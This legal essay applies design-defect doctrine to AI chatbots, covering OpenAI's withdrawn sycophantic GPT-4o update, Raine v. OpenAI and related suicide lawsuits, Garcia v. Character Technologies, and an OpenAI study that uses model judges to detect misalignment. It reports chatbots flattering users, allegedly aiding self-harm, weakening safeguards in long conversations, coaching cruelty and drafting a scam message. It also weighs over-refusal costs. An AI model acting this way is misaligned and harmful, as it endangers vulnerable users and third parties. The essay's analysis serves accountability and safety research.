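Harcourt relied only on the consumer test and argued that nobody expects a toddler to be able to drive a car. The court said that this might be true but was not enough, because nearly every injury is unexpected and every product that hurt someone would then be defective. It also doubted that drivers share any assumptions about how a car should protect a small child who finds it open with the key inside. The trial judge had remarked that the car might well be defective, but Harcourt lost because she had given up the risk-benefit test before the trial.

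The drivers whom a navigation app stranded in the snow might have the same difficulty, leaving aside whether anyone was injured. They didn't expect to spend the night on a county road, but a court that followed *Harcourt* would look for a shared assumption about how such an app should combine the diversions from seven collisions, and there probably isn't one. The drivers would do better under the risk-utility test, because adding up seven numbers is a very easy precaution.

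### The reasonable alternative design

The Restatement (Third) abandoned the consumer test for most design cases. According to a review on the law site Jotwell, its drafters thought the test encouraged excessive liability. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks and if leaving out that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe".

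Section 2(b) differs from *Barker*'s second test in two ways. It requires the injured person to show that the alternative existed, whereas in California the maker has to defend the design it chose. It also covers only foreseeable risks, whereas Tobriner allowed jurors to use hindsight.

A claimant usually has to describe a safer alternative design even if she thinks a whole category of product is too dangerous to sell. The drafters' examples include firearms, alcoholic drinks and above-ground swimming pools. They reason that legislatures and agencies are better placed than courts to decide whether people should be able to buy such products. Someone suing over an AI companion would therefore generally have to describe a safer one, rather than argue that nobody should sell them.

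The states have gone in different directions. Clune's survey covers the 50 states and Washington, D.C. The main groups are these:

| Rule in 2024 | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations alone | 7 | Kansas, Nevada |
| Consumer expectations, plus proof of an alternative design | 5 | Indiana, Virginia |
| Risk-utility, plus proof of an alternative design | 16 | Michigan, Texas |
| Either test, as the injured person prefers | 5 | Pennsylvania, Washington |
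| Either test, but only risk-utility if the case is too complex for everyday experience | 4 | California, Colorado |

The other 14 use variations. In Illinois, for instance, both sides may argue the case as they like, but once either introduces an alternative design, the jury receives only the risk-utility instruction.

Scholars disagree about how divided the courts are. Twerski (2025), in *A Quarter Century After the Products Liability Restatement*, finds that most jurisdictions have adopted the alternative-design standard, and that claimants invariably prove an alternative even where the law doesn't require one. Keating, in *Is The Third Restatement of Design Defect A Defective Product?*, still sees the law as sharply divided. Part of the disagreement is about how to classify jurisdictions. Clune counts 24 of the 51 as requiring an alternative design in all or nearly all cases, and the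 total passes half only if Maryland and New York, which require one for some claims, are included.

The differences can decide a case. California's courts have refused to apply the consumer test to a car roof that failed in a rollover. Ford made the same argument in Nevada, that no consumer has expectations about a roof's strength-to-weight ratio, and lost. Nevada's wording of the test, quoted in CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, is close to section 402A's, but the state's supreme court lets experts tell jurors about the risks. The jurors then decide whether the roof protected people less well than a reasonable consumer would expect.

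Arizona recently made its rule stricter. In 2019 the driver of a Toyota 4Runner fell asleep, crossed the centre line and hit the car carrying Shawn and Tanya Maywald. They sued Toyota because the 4Runner had no system to warn drivers who drift out of their lane. Beene (2026), in *Maywald v. Toyota*, held that an injured person must prove both that the product was defective, meaning unsafe for normal use, and that the defect made it unreasonably dangerous. The two tests apply only to the second requirement. The Maywalds could not prove the first because a driver who is asleep is not using a car normally. California has rejected this double requirement since 1972 because it puts too heavy a burden on injured people.

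### The balance as a formula

Clune notes that the drafters of the Restatement (Third) openly acknowledged returning to a formula for negligence from Judge Learned Hand. In Hand's formula, someone is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The same idea works for a feature that a maker left out of a design. For a chatbot without a particular safeguard, it can be written like this:

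**The design is defective if N × (p₀ − p₁) × L > (N × q × c) + K**

The left side is the harm the safeguard would prevent in a year, and the right side is what the safeguard would cost. Suppose the safeguard stops conversations in which the chatbot might encourage self-harm, but also blocks some harmless requests, such as a novelist's question about poisons. All the numbers below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
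|---|---|---|
| N | Conversations a year, nearly all of them harmless | 100 million |
| p₀ | Chance of grave harm per conversation without the safeguard | 1 in 10 million |
| p₁ | Chance of grave harm per conversation with it | 1 in 50 million |
| L | Value placed on avoiding one grave harm | $10 million |
| q | Share of conversations with a wrongful refusal | 0.5% |
| c | Cost to the user of one wrongful refusal | $20 |
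| K | Cost of building and running the safeguard for a year | $5 million |

The safeguard would reduce grave harms from ten a year to two, and preventing those eight harms is worth $80 million. It would also wrongly refuse 500,000 requests, which would cost users $10 million, and running it would cost another $5 million. The design is defective because the developer left out a $15 million precaution that would have prevented $80 million of harm.

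Now suppose the safeguard wrongly refuses 5% of requests instead, with every other number the same. Five million refusals cost users $100 million, and the total cost rises to $105 million. This is more than the $80 million of harm prevented, so the chatbot is not defective for lacking the safeguard. It would be defective if the rate of wrongful refusals were below 3.75%.

If the jurors can't tell from the evidence whether the rate is above or below 3.75%, the burden of proof decides the case. The developer loses under *Barker*, and the injured person loses under section 2(b). GM complained in *Soule* that *Barker* forces a maker to "prove a negative", that no safer design exists. Baxter replied that the maker only has to show that the benefits of its design outweigh the dangers, not that it chose the safest possible design.

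The formula compares the chatbot with and without one feature. *Barker*'s wording instead refers to the benefits and dangers of the whole design, which can give a different answer. If each conversation is worth $3 to its user, the chatbot produces $300 million of benefit a year against $100 million of grave harm, so it passes the whole-design comparison even without the cheap safeguard. *Risk-Utility Balancing in Design Defect Cases* reports from a national survey of appeal decisions that courts generally describe this wider comparison but intend jurors to make the narrower one, and that jurors ordinarily do.

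Arizona seems to have chosen the wider one. According to the law firm JSH's summary, *Maywald v. Toyota Motor Corp., No. CV-25-0009-PR* (2026), evidence about an alternative design may inform the jury there but cannot replace an assessment of the product as sold. This approach favours makers of very useful products, because a large total benefit can outweigh the product's risks even when the maker left out a cheap precaution.

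Real juries don't get a table like the one above, and courts give the factors no fixed weights. The result would depend heavily on the $20 assigned to a wrongful refusal. That figure is probably too high for the novelist, and far too low for someone who asks how much of a medicine is safe, gets no answer and takes too much. *Barker* cites a similar problem with cars, where moving a fuel tank might have prevented the explosion that injured one passenger but might also have made other, more common accidents worse.

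### Vague expectations and obvious dangers

GM wanted the court in *Soule* to abolish the consumer test, which it called an "unworkable, amorphic, fleeting standard". It argued that the test depends on the unstable opinions of people who know little about how safe a car can be. It also thought jurors would focus on one injured person and one component, and forget that the same car has to suit everyone else. Masterman and Viscusi also find the test impossible to apply predictably, and especially unsuitable for complex products and for markets where consumers differ a lot. A general-purpose chatbot fits both descriptions because a lonely teenager and a programmer may expect very different things from it.

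Baxter answered that ordinary people do have some legitimate expectations, and that the test works if courts confine it to those. This deals with the Camaro, but it moves much of the uncertainty to an earlier stage. Under the notes to California's standard jury instructions, in Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, the judge must first decide whether the consumer test can apply to the product at all. Judges have been inconsistent about this. One California court applied the test to an airbag that went off in a low-speed collision, and four years later another refused to.

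Clune defends the consumer expectations test on different grounds, arguing that critics underestimate jurors, who can weigh expert evidence about what is reasonable to expect, as they do in Nevada. Her argument supports keeping the test alongside risk-utility, which is all she proposes, better than it answers the complaint about predictability. But dropping the test wouldn't make the law predictable either, since the risk-utility factors are also poorly defined, according to Masterman and Viscusi.

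Another weakness of the consumer test is that it can excuse a danger because it is obvious. Under the original wording of section 402A, a maker could escape liability for a machine with exposed blades by pointing out that nobody would expect it to be safe. The Supreme Court of California faced this problem in 1972 in a case about a power mower with an unguarded hole. Jury instructions at the time required an injured person to prove that he had been unaware of the defect. The court held that the mower could be defective even though the hole was in plain sight.

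*Barker*'s second test solves this for California, since jurors can find that a guard would have been worth its cost whatever users expected. The objection still applies in the seven states that use only consumer expectations. It could matter for AI products, because users may come to expect a danger they have read about for years, even if it is as great as before.

### Expensive proof and hindsight

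Risk-utility balancing avoids these problems but costs much more to argue. The two sides in *Soule* called experts in biomechanics, metallurgy, orthopaedics, design engineering and crash simulation. A claimant with weak expert evidence can lose under both tests. In *Jauregui v. Paccar Inc* (2026), a Ninth Circuit case about a driver-assistance system under Arizona law, the judges found that an expert's opinion had too little connection to data and that the claimant had not established what consumers would expect of the system.

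Shifting the burden of proof is the main remedy. In the California Court of Appeal's *Pietrone v. American Honda Motor Co* (1987), the injured person's lawyer offered to produce admissions by Honda's own expert about alternative designs, but didn't have to, because the trial judge decided that the jury could already consider the design and Honda presented no defence. Nebraska's supreme court reached a similar view in a different way. It stopped requiring injured people to prove an alternative design because that requirement restored the burden that strict liability was supposed to remove.

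If claimants invariably prove an alternative design, as Twerski found, the requirement may be little burden to them, and the issue seems less important. But his evidence comes from court decisions, which would leave out anyone who never sued because they could not afford an expert. The problem could be worse with AI, since showing that a safeguard would have worked may require access to the model and to records of other users' conversations.

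The hindsight objection is that a maker has to choose a design before the accidents happen, while jurors judge it afterwards. Suppose the best estimate available when the developer released its chatbot was one grave harm in 100 million conversations, not one in 10 million. If the safeguard still prevented 80% of them, it would have seemed to prevent $8 million of harm a year at a cost of $15 million, and leaving it out would have been reasonable. The developer would have a good defence under section 2(b), but under *Barker* jurors could use what they know now and find the design defective.

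Tobriner accepted this result. A maker that took every reasonable precaution may not have been negligent, but its product can still be unsafe, and strict liability concerns the product. This is fair if the purpose is to decide who should bear a loss the injured person could not have prevented. It is weaker as an incentive, because nobody can guard against a risk that nobody could have known about, although the prospect of paying anyway may encourage a company to look harder for risks.

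Patients sued the drug company Gilead for delaying a safer HIV drug while it sold an older one, which they conceded was not defective. California's highest court rejected the claim by six votes to one in August 2026, according to Knobbe Martens' *No Duty to Innovate*. The majority worried that jurors would second-guess how companies allocate their research money. By the same logic, an AI company would not be liable merely for delaying a safer model, and an injured user would still have to show that the model she used was defective.

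### Where intent still matters

Neither test depends on what the maker intended, but the maker's state of mind can affect a case in other ways. Harcourt's first complaint against Tesla included claims for negligence and intentional misrepresentation, which concern the company's conduct, but she dropped them before the trial. A maker's knowledge can also help show that a risk was foreseeable, as section 2(b) requires.

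A defendant's intent and knowledge matter most for punitive damages, which courts award to punish the defendant, in addition to compensating the injured person. In California, punitive damages require malice, fraud or oppression, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, for example, a 1972 Ford Pinto burst into flames when another car hit it from behind at roughly 30 miles an hour. The jury used only the consumer test to decide whether the Pinto was defective, so Ford's knowledge was irrelevant to that question. But there was evidence that Ford knew the fuel tank's position was unsafe, and the jury added $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

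The invented chatbot would be equally defective whether its developer had never thought of the safeguard or had calculated that it would prevent eight grave harms a year and left it out to save the $15 million. An injured user would receive the same compensation in both cases, but she would have a strong claim to punitive damages only in the second.

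## ChatGPT's flattery and the lawsuits over users' deaths

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time, because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. Four months later the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued the company over the same model, and more than 30 similar suits are now before one California judge. OpenAI admits the update was a mistake but denies that ChatGPT caused the boy's death. No jury has yet decided whether the chatbot is defective.

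### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions, none of which the company had intended.

In one stage of training, the model writes answers that are scored on several signals, and it becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and some other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy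 in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. No test measured sycophancy directly, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release checked mostly for harm by malicious users, so a model that agreed too readily with a well-meaning user could easily pass them.

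The update had tested well, but a few people had felt uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday the company had seen enough to change the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. It also promised to block future releases over problems of this kind even if users like the new model.

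This is the company's own account, published a week after the event. It is unusually frank but gives no figures for how many users tried the update or how much they preferred it.

### What flattery does to people

Experiments by outside researchers support the idea that people like being agreed with. Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone.

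The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in all. In one, people talked to a model about a real conflict in their lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic model were more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye, Globig and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in politics. In three experiments with 3,285 participants, people preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made their views more extreme and more certain. Participants also tended to see the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as biased.

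That last result matters for any standard based on users' views. If people can't tell that a chatbot is flattering them, their ratings won't reveal it, and a company that relies on those ratings may train its chatbot to flatter. But these were short conversations about quarrels and politics, so they are weak evidence of how a chatbot affects a distressed teenager who talks to it for hours a day.

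### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* sets out their allegations, which no court has tested.

The Raines allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant over several months. They say it presented itself as understanding him better than his family did, discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt, gave him information about ways to end his life and offered to help him write a farewell letter.

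The Raines blame these replies on the design of GPT-4o. By default, it remembered personal details from one conversation to the next. It used human-like language, expressed empathy, flattered and agreed with users, ended its replies in ways that kept the conversation going, and was available at any hour. The Raines also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week so that it could launch the model a day before a Google event.

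The Raines also allege that OpenAI could have intervened. They say its monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The system never ended a conversation, although ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics. But the software was far from perfect, since by the Raines' own account it gave the last image Adam uploaded a risk score of zero.

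The sycophantic update came out two weeks after Adam's death, so it can't have contributed. The Raines claim that GPT-4o was already too agreeable before the update. If they are right, OpenAI's rollback fixed less than it seemed to, because the version it restored may well have been much like the one Adam used.

### The coordinated cases

In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought together twelve suits against OpenAI as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order paused the cases, including any argument over whether the claims were legally sound, until a judge took charge of them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages of the five people who had died in the first eight cases: 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.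 Three of the five were adults, whom safeguards for children alone would not have covered.

By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest suits is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, a year after Adam Raine and after OpenAI had promised several improvements. If his father's allegations are true, the problem wasn't confined to the early 2025 version of GPT-4o.

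*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and Nebraska, also sued the company on October 14, 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge refused to halt a suit about a man who killed his mother and then himself. The judge ruled only that the state cases would not settle everything. The claims over the mother's death are closer to those of the people in the oncoming car in *Elmore*, because she was not the one talking to ChatGPT.

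The families' lawyers rely on both of California's tests for defective design. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes how they do so in the case of Zane Shamblin, who was 23. Under the risk-utility test, they argue that safer alternatives were available. Harcourt's loss in the Tesla case shows why it is prudent to argue under both.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI mainly answers the Raines by denying that ChatGPT caused their son's death. In a court filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company calls the death "a tragedy" but says his full chat history shows that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

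Those earlier thoughts make the family's case much harder, because nobody can observe what Adam would have done without the chatbot. The claim could still succeed, since a product can harm someone who was already in danger. In a television interview that Edelson PC quotes, Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week who die by suicide had probably talked about it with ChatGPT. He was presumably reasoning from the number of users and ordinary suicide rates, and the figure does not show that ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. Many deaths would follow conversations with a chatbot this popular even if it were harmless, so a jury needs evidence from the conversations themselves.

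The 100 referrals help OpenAI less on the question of design, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and, a few messages later, give information that a crisis line would withhold. The Raines allege roughly this. OpenAI described a similar weakness in August 2025, on the day the Raines sued. It wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and that ChatGPT might at first point someone to a hotline but eventually give an answer that goes against those safeguards.

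OpenAI also argues that Adam misused ChatGPT. LexisNexis' *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen’s death* quotes the company's list of types of misuse, which includes "unintended use" and "unforeseeable use". PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* adds that OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

Under *Barker*, showing that the use was unintended isn't enough, and OpenAI would have trouble arguing that it was unforeseeable. The company had published instructions on how ChatGPT should respond to people who talk about suicide, and it tested its models on such conversations. A term in the usage policies doesn't make the use less foreseeable, and a boy thinking about suicide is especially unlikely to read it.

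### A product or a service

The strict liability claims can succeed only if ChatGPT is a product. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings. If the court agrees, the families would lose these claims and have to rely on others, such as negligence. The question was still open at the start of December 2026.

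Courts in California have given some support to OpenAI's position. In 2023 a state judge dismissed a claim about Facebook's design because a platform that connects its users seemed more like a service than a product. The same year, a federal judge in California hearing claims about social media declined to classify whole platforms and considered each disputed feature separately. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes courts as generally moving in this direction, focusing less on the label and more on whether the complaint concerns the kinds of choices that product liability already covers, such as warnings, default settings and safeguards.

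The feature-by-feature approach seems better suited to ChatGPT. The Facebook judge's reason applies poorly to it, since ChatGPT does not mainly connect people with each other. Its memory setting starts out the same for every user, much like the bracket on Soule's Camaro. But its replies differ from user to user and look much less like a mass-produced good.

### Garcia and the line between design and content

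A federal court in Florida dealt with that problem in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Character.AI is a companion app in which people talk to invented characters. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that the company designed the characters to mimic human behaviour and mannerisms. According to Megan Garcia's suit, her 14-year-old son became addicted to the app, his mental health declined, and he died by suicide less than a year after he began using it.

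The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the app was a service. It also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, gave its users a right to receive what the characters wrote. The judge let the company invoke its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

She let most of the claims proceed and treated the app as a product. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her as allowing claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the boy could have had the harmful conversations only because of the alleged design defects. Under this distinction, a missing age check would count as design, while a character's gloomy opinion about life would count as content, as it would in a book or a film.

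This line is fairly clear for an age check and much less clear for sycophancy. A tendency to agree looks like design because it comes from training and OpenAI could change it for every user at once. But users encounter it only as words on a screen, so a jury deciding whether GPT-4o was too agreeable would have to read what it wrote. The best way to apply *Garcia* is probably to treat those words as evidence of the design and ask whether the same tendency appears across many conversations. A pattern over months would then be much stronger evidence than one terrible sentence.

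Garcia's case never reached a jury because Character Technologies and Google, which she had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families. They did not publish the terms. The 2025 ruling decided only that her claims could go ahead, assuming the facts were as she described them, and California judges don't have to follow it.

### Three standards and two products

Taking the allegations as true for the sake of comparison, the standards give these results:

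| Standard | The April 2025 update | ChatGPT as the Raines describe it | Character.AI as Garcia described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer intent | Fails by the written rules, passes by what the training rewarded | Fails if OpenAI meant the model to protect people in crisis, passes if it mainly meant to keep them talking | Largely passes |
| User expectation | Uncertain, because users liked it | Probably fails | Probably fails for a child, uncertain for an adult |
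| Risk-utility | Fails, because a better version was ready | Depends on the side effects of the safeguards | Probably fails if an age check was cheap and would have worked |

Character.AI is the simpler product to judge by its developer's intentions. The company set out to make lifelike characters that people would want to talk to, and it did. It surely never wanted a child to die, but the boy's attachment to the characters was close to the purpose of the app. In the DeepMind scheme, this would be a structural risk rather than misalignment. A researcher who looked only for departures from the developer's plan might find little wrong with the app until the boy's last conversations with it.

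### What OpenAI intended

The April update is harder to classify because OpenAI's written rules conflicted with its training choices. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so the model was misaligned by that standard. But OpenAI also chose to reward answers that people liked, checked that people liked the result, and released it for that reason. Judged by those choices, the model did what OpenAI had trained it to do.

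Shah and colleagues would side with the written rules, since they treat a reward that produces behaviour the designers wouldn't want as a fault in the training. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update is good evidence that it didn't want this behaviour, but that evidence comes from what the company did afterwards. Another company with the same model might have noticed the flattery, welcomed the extra use and kept the update. It would then have had a much better argument that the model was doing what the company intended.

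In the Raine case, even the written rules point in two directions. Edelson PC traces how they changed:

- From July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content, with a reply such as "I can't answer that".
- In May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, the Model Spec replaced them. ChatGPT was now to let people feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, and it "should not change or quit the conversation".
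- In February 2025 OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and dealt with it under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations. The model still had to avoid encouraging or enabling self-harm.

The Raines read the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the passage they reproduce covers only content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. Someone who says that he feels hopeless isn't asking for any of that. They also call the later rules contradictory because they required the model both to stay in the conversation and to avoid making things worse. Crisis line volunteers do both every day, but a model that tends to agree with people may not manage it for hours at a time. A developer that knows about this tendency should probably not instruct the model to continue the conversation.

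If ChatGPT wrote what the Raines allege, it followed the rule about staying in the conversation and broke the rule about not enabling self-harm. Whether it was misaligned then depends on which rule better reflects what OpenAI wanted. The Raines argue that OpenAI wanted engagement above all, and that the death was "not a glitch" but the predictable result of deliberate choices. In AI researchers' terms, this amounts to saying that ChatGPT was aligned with its developer. OpenAI's statement that its safeguards weaken in long conversations is much closer to an admission of misalignment.

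Under the developer-intent standard, the model therefore counts as most aligned when the allegations against the company are most serious. California's design tests avoid this result by excluding intent, although the Raines' evidence about Altman's motives could still matter for punitive damages.

### Liking an answer and expecting it to be safe

OpenAI's user test measured whether people liked the update, whereas the consumer-expectations test concerns how safe people expect a product to be. A driver may like a car whose warning lights never come on and still expect a warning when the brakes are failing. Similarly, people who give a thumbs-up to a flattering answer may assume that the chatbot would tell them if they were making a serious mistake. The participants who saw the agreeable chatbot as unbiased seem to have made a similar assumption.

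A court would therefore be wrong to treat high ratings as proof that a chatbot met its users' expectations. Low ratings wouldn't prove that it failed to meet them, because people also dislike being told they are wrong. Users' reactions can help a company find many kinds of failure, but they are a poor guide to failures that users enjoy, such as flattery.

Users' expectations about flattery may be too vague for the consumer-expectations test. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* points out that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. Some users want a blunt critic, while others prefer encouragement. A judge following *Soule* might well decide that jurors can't determine from everyday experience how agreeable a chatbot should be.

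The gravest allegations are different because people don't need to understand language models to expect that a chatbot sold to the public won't help a 16-year-old plan his own death. This is much closer to Baxter's example of a car that explodes at a stoplight than to the Camaro's wheel bracket. A judge could reasonably let jurors apply the consumer test to that conduct and the risk-utility test to memory, tone and general warmth.

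### Children and people in crisis

The legal test refers to an *ordinary* consumer, so the injured person's own expectations aren't decisive, but it leaves open who the ordinary consumer of a chatbot is. Teenagers are ordinary users of ChatGPT, and Adam Raine was a paying subscriber, so comparing him with the toddler in *Harcourt* would be a weak argument for OpenAI, since nobody expects a two-year-old to operate a car. In the petition attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's order, the families' lawyers cite a survey in which twice as many teenagers said they used ChatGPT for schoolwork as in 2023.

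It would still be odd to define safety by what teenagers expect. A lonely 15-year-old may expect a chatbot to take his side and keep his secrets like a loyal friend, and a chatbot that did so could be very dangerous for him. Parents often choose what their children may use, and their expectations are at least about safety, though they can be wrong about how a chatbot works. Mathias Habib's father told reporters that the family had never worried about ChatGPT: "We felt that our son is totally safe."

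People in crisis are a harder case because many are adults entitled to make their own decisions. Someone who wants to die may want the chatbot to help, and a model that sincerely tried to do what they asked might count as aligned under Christiano's definition. The revised Model Spec warns against privately deciding what a user "really" wants. That advice is sound for a user writing an angry email but much less convincing for one who is suicidal, because the wish to die may pass and the harm can't be undone.

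The most defensible test is probably what people expect in advance, when they are well, of a product they know children and distressed people will use. Drivers form their expectations of seat belts before a crash, and people can likewise expect in advance that a chatbot won't take them at their word in a crisis. This test also fits the emphasis on foreseeable use in *Barker*. But it goes somewhat beyond the words "ordinary consumer", and a court may not accept it. It also gives little weight to adults who would prefer to talk about suicide without a chatbot referring them to a crisis line.

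### The cost of a safer chatbot

Under risk-utility balancing, jurors can weigh the effects on all users instead of choosing one typical user. Distressed users count in proportion to their number and the harm they face, and everyone else counts through the inconvenience of the safeguards. In an October 2025 post that Edelson PC reproduces, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems. This loss corresponds to the wrongful refusals term in the formula for the invented chatbot.

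The balance is easy to judge for the April update. OpenAI preferred an earlier version and needed about a day to restore it. The update's other improvements may have had some value, but the company judged that they didn't justify the sycophancy. Anyone the update injured could point to the earlier version as an obvious alternative design.

The Raines can't use that alternative, because the earlier version is the one they are complaining about. They mostly want ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm and to end dangerous conversations. A flat refusal is cheap to build, but besides annoying users, it might leave a frightened person with nobody to talk to at four in the morning. In September 2025, a group of clinicians proposed a milder response to users who express suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT would immediately say that it isn't human and can't give the support the person needs, and would urge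 them to contact someone they trust or, in the United States, to call or text 988. OpenAI could reply that its 100 referrals were much the same thing, but the proposal differs in what ChatGPT would do next.

A safeguard that depends on the monitoring software could be more selective. If ChatGPT had handed conversations over to a human only when the software flagged self-harm with more than 90% confidence, it would have had 23 occasions to do so for Adam alone, by the Raines' figures. Jurors would also need to know how often the software flags people who are in no danger, such as a novelist or a nurse, with that much confidence, and only OpenAI has those records. Stricter rules for minors would affect adults less, but they require some way of knowing who is a minor. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory had already recorded that Adam was 16.

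Test results give the families some further support. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI later tested GPT-4o on long conversations, and the model's success rate at handling requests for self-harm instructions fell to 73.5%, from 100% on single questions. That is a poor result for a danger this grave, and a developer can find this kind of fault before release because long conversations are easy to simulate.

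A more general objection is that nobody can redesign a language model the way an engineer moves a fuel tank. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that when a generative AI system does something, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level, why". This makes it hard to prove which design choice led to a particular sentence. But the families don't need to prove that to show that OpenAI could have added a safeguard outside the model, such as an age check or a rule for handing over a conversation.

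## OpenAI's study of misalignment found through users' reactions

In January 2026, nine months after it withdrew the flattering update, OpenAI published a study that used ChatGPT users' reactions to look for failures. Sheahan starts from the idea that people respond differently when a model has not helped them, even if they don't know what went wrong. They may question an answer, complain, or grow more discouraged as the conversation goes on.

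### From a change of mood to a diagnosis

The study uses OpenAI's own reasoning models as judges to read past conversations, but only those of users whose settings let the company use their data to improve its models. A judge looks for a point where the user's mood gets worse and checks whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused the change. If so, it explains the fault and quotes the evidence. The models then group the faults so that researchers can see patterns.

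The judge's second step should remove cases where a user is unhappy for some reason other than a failure by ChatGPT, such as a divorce or ChatGPT rightly refusing a request. OpenAI sensibly doesn't train ChatGPT to improve this measure, since a model trained to keep people cheerful would probably learn to flatter them again.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec. Mood is therefore a useful starting point for finding violations, but Sheahan does not report how common they were. If 1 in 100 ordinary conversations contained a violation, about 2 in 100 of those with worsening moods would, and the other 98 would be false leads. The ratio also doesn't show that the violations caused the bad moods.

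The judges score each fault from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (the most severe). To test them, OpenAI combined real conversations with ones in which testers had tried to provoke bad behaviour, and compared the judges' scores with those of human experts. GPT-5's scores came closest to the experts', followed by those of the older models o3 and o1. GPT-5 also had the best F1 score, a measure that rises when a judge finds more of the real faults and falls when it raises more false alarms. Since o1 was about a year old, this kind of audit had become practical very recently.

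The judges also detected known differences between models without being told what to look for. For example, they found GPT-5 less colloquial than GPT-4o and less likely to say untrue things.

### Four conversations

The spreadsheet macro best shows what a user's reaction can add. A check against the written rules might have caught ChatGPT's failure to ask, but nobody reading only the request and the code could have known that it had guessed wrong. That became clear only when the user came back, surprised and annoyed, and explained what had happened.

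In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by asking whether to take the obvious next step instead of taking it, until the user told it to stop. Each question was harmless on its own, and Sheahan classifies the pattern as a borderline violation of a rule against redundant text. A rule telling ChatGPT to ask more often would have helped the first user and irritated the second.

The dating example involves harm to someone other than the user. A user was interested in a girl and wanted to make her cry, and ChatGPT gave step-by-step advice and went along with increasingly extreme tactics. The judge noticed the conversation because the user grew anxious and began to measure their worth by whether she replied. But the rule that ChatGPT broke, against negativity towards individuals, protects the girl. The judge might have missed the conversation if a calm user had brought the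 same plan.

Detecting the suspected scam depended even more on luck, and Sheahan calls it "a fortunate catch". A user asked ChatGPT to rewrite a message begging someone for a gift card. ChatGPT had earlier cautioned against asking for money, but then wrote a polished appeal. The judge flagged the conversation because the messages described distress, which it attributed to the user. It then identified the mixture of romance and money as a common pattern in fraud.

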